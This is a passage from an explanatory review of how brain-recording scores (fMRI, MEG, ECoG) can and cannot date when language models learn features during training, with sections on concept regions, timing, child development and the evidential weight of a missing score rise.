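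The Pereira data have only five suitable networks, so the chance rank there is 3. In the clearest case, Llama with instructions on the 90-story data, the matching expert ranked first or second in every region, and displacement was 1.56. Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12. The team reported each combination at its best layer and settings, which inflates the figures. But after the same selection, displacement averaged only 0.31 when experts were assigned to regions at random, compared with 0.55 for the real assignment.

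Across all 62 people, the matching expert's correlation score in its own region was only 0.0006 to 0.0014 higher than the other experts' scores. Llama's whole-brain score for the 49 *Little Prince* listeners rose by 0.1% with instructions and 1.0% with fine-tuning, but neither change was significant.

A researcher who tracked only the whole-brain score would miss a shift like this during training. Even tracking the right region might not reveal it, because a difference of 0.001 is hard to follow from one checkpoint to the next.

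The experiment also provides little evidence about single features. In the clearest case, scoring each region only when the story dealt with its domain did not increase displacement. The numerical expert's advantage, for example, seems to come from how it represents the whole story, not just the parts about numbers.

### Concepts outside the language network

The localizer selects areas that respond more to sentences than to non-words, so a score from the language network favours features that sentences have and non-words lack, such as grammar and word meaning. Knowledge of what a bird is may also affect areas that respond to pictures of birds, but the localizer leaves those areas out unless they meet the same test.

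Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for such areas. They used an earlier Pereira experiment in which 17 people saw 180 concepts in three forms: a sentence containing the word, a picture with the word, and a cloud of related words. For each voxel, the team averaged the responses to each concept in each form and computed

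consistency = [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, clouds) + r(clouds, pictures)] / 3

where each r is a correlation over the 180 concepts. A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three forms has high consistency.

Consistent voxels clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere, in the temporal lobe, the inferior frontal lobe and areas involved in vision on the underside of the brain. Ryskina and colleagues then used 15 models to predict brain responses. Across 360 areas of cortex, the models' scores correlated with consistency at 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. In the visual region, scores rose with consistency (average correlation 0.33) but not with how strongly voxels responded to language (0.01).

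The sentence result may be inflated in the same way as scores from shuffled splits. The team describes splitting the data by stimulus, so sentences about the same concept could fall in both the fitting and test sets. The word-cloud result avoids this problem because the team averaged the responses to each concept's clouds into one. However, the team told participants to think about the word's meaning, which may have led them to picture the object. People following a story may do this less.

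A score from the language network is therefore a reasonable way to check for subject–verb agreement, but it could miss much of the effect of a feature that represents places or objects. The reverse is true of a score from the visual region.

### Different dates in different language regions

The date can vary even within the language network. Liu and colleagues, who followed Pythia models through training, put the temporal lobe before frontal areas in their summary. However, the dates behind this order, from Pythia-1B, are not for the brain score itself but for the gap between two groups of layers:

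gap = mean score of layers 4 to 15 − mean score of the other layers

They looked for when the gap became reliable and for a change point, where its level shifted abruptly. Their results are given below in tokens.

| Region | First sign of a gap | Change point |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior temporal | By 0.13 billion | 1.07 billion |
| Posterior temporal | By 0.13 billion | None given |
| Inferior frontal | None given | 0.13 billion |
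| Middle frontal | 0.07 billion, but not stable | About 134 billion |

When the regions are ordered by change point, the inferior frontal regions come before the anterior temporal one, the opposite of the order in the summary. The middle frontal change point is about a thousand times later than the inferior frontal one, but the gap in the middle frontal region was small and unstable. Lepori and colleagues also found little in the middle frontal gyrus that a language model's features could predict beyond surprisal, so it would be a poor region for dating when most features emerge.

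### Single words and slow signals

How quickly a recording method responds also affects which features it can detect. For *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (2025), Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of people listening to *The Little Prince* in French. Information about a speech sound peaked about 150 milliseconds after the sound began and quickly disappeared. Information about a word's frequency and part of speech appeared up to a second before the word, peaked about 350 milliseconds after the word began and lasted up to two seconds.

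fMRI captures features that persist across words, such as the topic or who is present in a scene, better than features that change from word to word. The audiobook has 14,353 words in about 90 minutes, or 2.7 words a second. If the fMRI signal averaged evenly over five seconds, each average would cover about 13 words. It would keep all the variance of a feature whose value stayed the same for all 13 words, but only 1/13, or about 8%, of the variance of a feature whose value changed independently with each word.

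Subject-verb agreement can span just a few words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model has to track the subject's number for only five words, from "keys" to "are", which take less than two seconds to say. fMRI mixes the response to those words with the response to the words around them, while MEG or ECoG could isolate the response to the verb.

A slow signal such as fMRI may also hide features whose neural patterns change quickly. Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, propose that the brain holds several levels of language features at once, each in a neural code that changes over time. If the pattern for a feature changes within a second, fMRI averages the successive patterns.

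Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, show what timing can add. They used MEG from three people who had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and 22 language models. They fitted the regression in the opposite direction to an encoding model, predicting a layer's activations from the MEG signal at each moment around a word. For nine layers per model, they took the average of the times at which the score was within 5% of its peak, and then computed

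temporal score = correlation between a layer's depth and its peak time

Deeper layers matched later responses. The temporal score was 0.99 for the average of nine models and 0.85 for GPT-2 XL. Untrained models did not show this order. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) found the same order in ECoG recordings, particularly in Broca's area, a frontal language region.

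Raugel and colleagues conclude that models and brains follow a similar sequence of computations, but there may be a simpler explanation. Deep layers contain more information about the surrounding text, which the brain may hold for longer after each word. The scores for deep layers would then stay near their peak for longer, making the average peak time later even if the brain did not perform the same operations in the same order.

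The temporal score also depends on the model's size and context length. In the Pythia family, it rose from a non-significant 0.44 at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.19 with one word of text to 0.93 with 1,000 words. A researcher who uses small models or short contexts might never see the order appear. Because none of the 22 models was an intermediate checkpoint, the study can't show when in training it appears.

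The closest evidence on timing comes from vision. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) followed the image model DINOv3 through training and recorded when each brain score reached half its final value. This happened later for fMRI regions farther from the primary visual cortex (r = 0.91) and for later parts of the MEG response (r = 0.84). The timing also depended on the type of score. The temporal score reached the halfway point after 0.7% of training, the ordinary encoding score after 2%, and a score for the match between layers and regions after 4%.

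One model and one set of brain recordings can thus give dates for when a feature emerges that differ almost sixfold. Language may behave differently, because hearing a story does not involve the same series of visual areas. But the same analysis is possible with Pythia's checkpoints and existing MEG recordings. For subject-verb agreement, a researcher could compare the brain-prediction score in the first half second after each verb with the score over a longer period.

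### Children, adults and readers

Nearly all the brain data in this field come from adults who already know the language, so a rise in the brain score shows that a model has become more similar to a mature language system. If a model at an early checkpoint represents words much as a three-year-old does, adult recordings might not reveal it.

Evanson and colleagues directly compared three age groups by predicting features of speech from brain recordings. Their 46 participants, aged 2 to 46, had more than 7,400 electrodes in total, implanted as part of their treatment for epilepsy. Prediction scores for speech sounds did not differ significantly between the groups. Scores for word features were lower in children aged 2 to 5 than in those aged 6 to 11 (p = 0.039) or in people aged 12 and over (p = 0.034).

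They then did the same with Llama 3.1, before any training and after 15.6 trillion tokens:

training gain = score with the trained model − score with the untrained model

The gain was larger in both older groups than in the youngest (p = 0.021 and 0.041). Evanson and colleagues conclude that language representations change in similar ways in the developing brain and in models during training.

The comparison includes only the start and end of training, so it can't support much about what happens in between. It shows that what Llama learned is easier to find in older brains, but not that Llama learned childlike features first. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) seems to have misread the comparison, since it uses the phrase "analysis of model checkpoints" for what appears to be the same result. Even with checkpoints, there would be no obvious way to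 convert a child's age into a number of training tokens.

The age difference has several possible causes. *The Little Prince* is a difficult book for a two-year-old, so the youngest children may have known fewer of the words or paid less attention. Electrode placement also depended on each patient's treatment, and severe epilepsy can affect how language develops. The similar scores for speech sounds make a general loss of signal in young children less likely, but they don't rule out the other explanations.

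Greater language skill can go with a lower brain score. In *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scanned 23 Cantonese-speaking children during a four-minute story and computed brain scores from the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. Among the 16 children with full test results, those with better literacy had lower brain scores in some regions.

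This probably reflects the method more than reading. He and colleagues fitted each encoding model on the other children's responses to the same story, so the score partly measures how typical a child's response is. Seven of the 16 children had a specific learning disorder. A good reader could score low by responding differently from the other children.

Development also affects the left–right difference that Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier followed in OLMo-2. *Language development in the brain* (Michalowski, 2026) reports that researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute have scanned hundreds of children and adolescents. The left side of the brain already handles language by age four, although the institute notes that the network is still changing in adolescence. Four-year-olds are still learning a good deal of grammar, so the timing of left-sidedness in children need not match its timing in a model.

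Among adults, the listener's language seems to affect how well a model predicts responses more than where it predicts them. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* found that the areas multilingual BERT predicted in English, French and Chinese speakers overlapped substantially. But OLMo-2's left–right difference appeared later in training for French and Chinese listeners than for English ones, and its whole-brain pattern in Japanese film viewers depended on the language of the scene descriptions.

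### Features that leave no trace in the recordings

A model can learn features that never affect a brain score. For example, it may need to track whether a token starts a word or continues one, but someone listening to a story hears no token boundaries. The model may also rely on a feature that tracks whether a bracket in a program is still open, but this feature will hardly vary over a story that contains no code, so it can't help predict responses to that story.

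Other features may affect the brain without affecting the score. On one of the 90-story test passages, Sourati and colleagues' encoding models captured a median of 18% to 29% of the explainable signal in each person. They therefore failed to predict most of the repeatable response, and part of it could depend on features the language models had learned.

Their spatial expert shows that a model can improve without a matching gain in its brain score. The fine-tuned version was among the most specialised experts, judged by how it predicted text from its own domain, yet in the story data its average rank in the spatial region was no better than chance. The version with an instruction did clearly better there. Researchers who had only the fine-tuned expert's brain scores might wrongly conclude that it had not specialised.

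A missing rise is therefore often weak evidence against a probe's date. Let s be the probability that a newly learned feature would visibly raise the score, and b the probability that something else would raise it at the same time. If these causes are independent, and the feature can't raise the score at t when the date is wrong, then

P(rise at t, if the date is right) = b + (1 − b)s

P(rise at t, if the date is wrong) = b

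Seeing no rise multiplies the odds that the date is right by 1 − s, and seeing a rise multiplies them by 1 + s(1 − b)/b.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that brain responses depend on the feature, a 50% chance that the chosen region and recording preserve the effect, and a 50% chance that the effect is large enough to detect above the noise. Then s is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2. These figures and the two values of b below are invented.

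| Chance that something else raises the score (b) | Even odds after a rise | Even odds after no rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.13 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

A rise is much stronger evidence than a missing rise when b is 0.1. If b is 0.6, a rise provides almost no evidence, and a missing rise is slightly more informative. The two are equally informative in this example when b is about 0.44. For Pythia's ordinary brain score, b is probably high between 0.5 and 8 billion tokens, but control regions and a word-vector baseline would lower it.

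Noise and small samples reduce s. In Sourati and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama experts, the matching expert's advantage was 0.00041 in the 49 *Little Prince* listeners and highly significant. In the three people who heard 90 stories, it was almost twice as large, at 0.00077, but not significant (p = 0.12). Long recordings make each person's score more precise, but they don't show how much scores vary between people. Even if a score rises in all three participants, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.25. That test therefore can't establish from three people that the rise is general, and a nonsignificant result is only weak evidence about the model.
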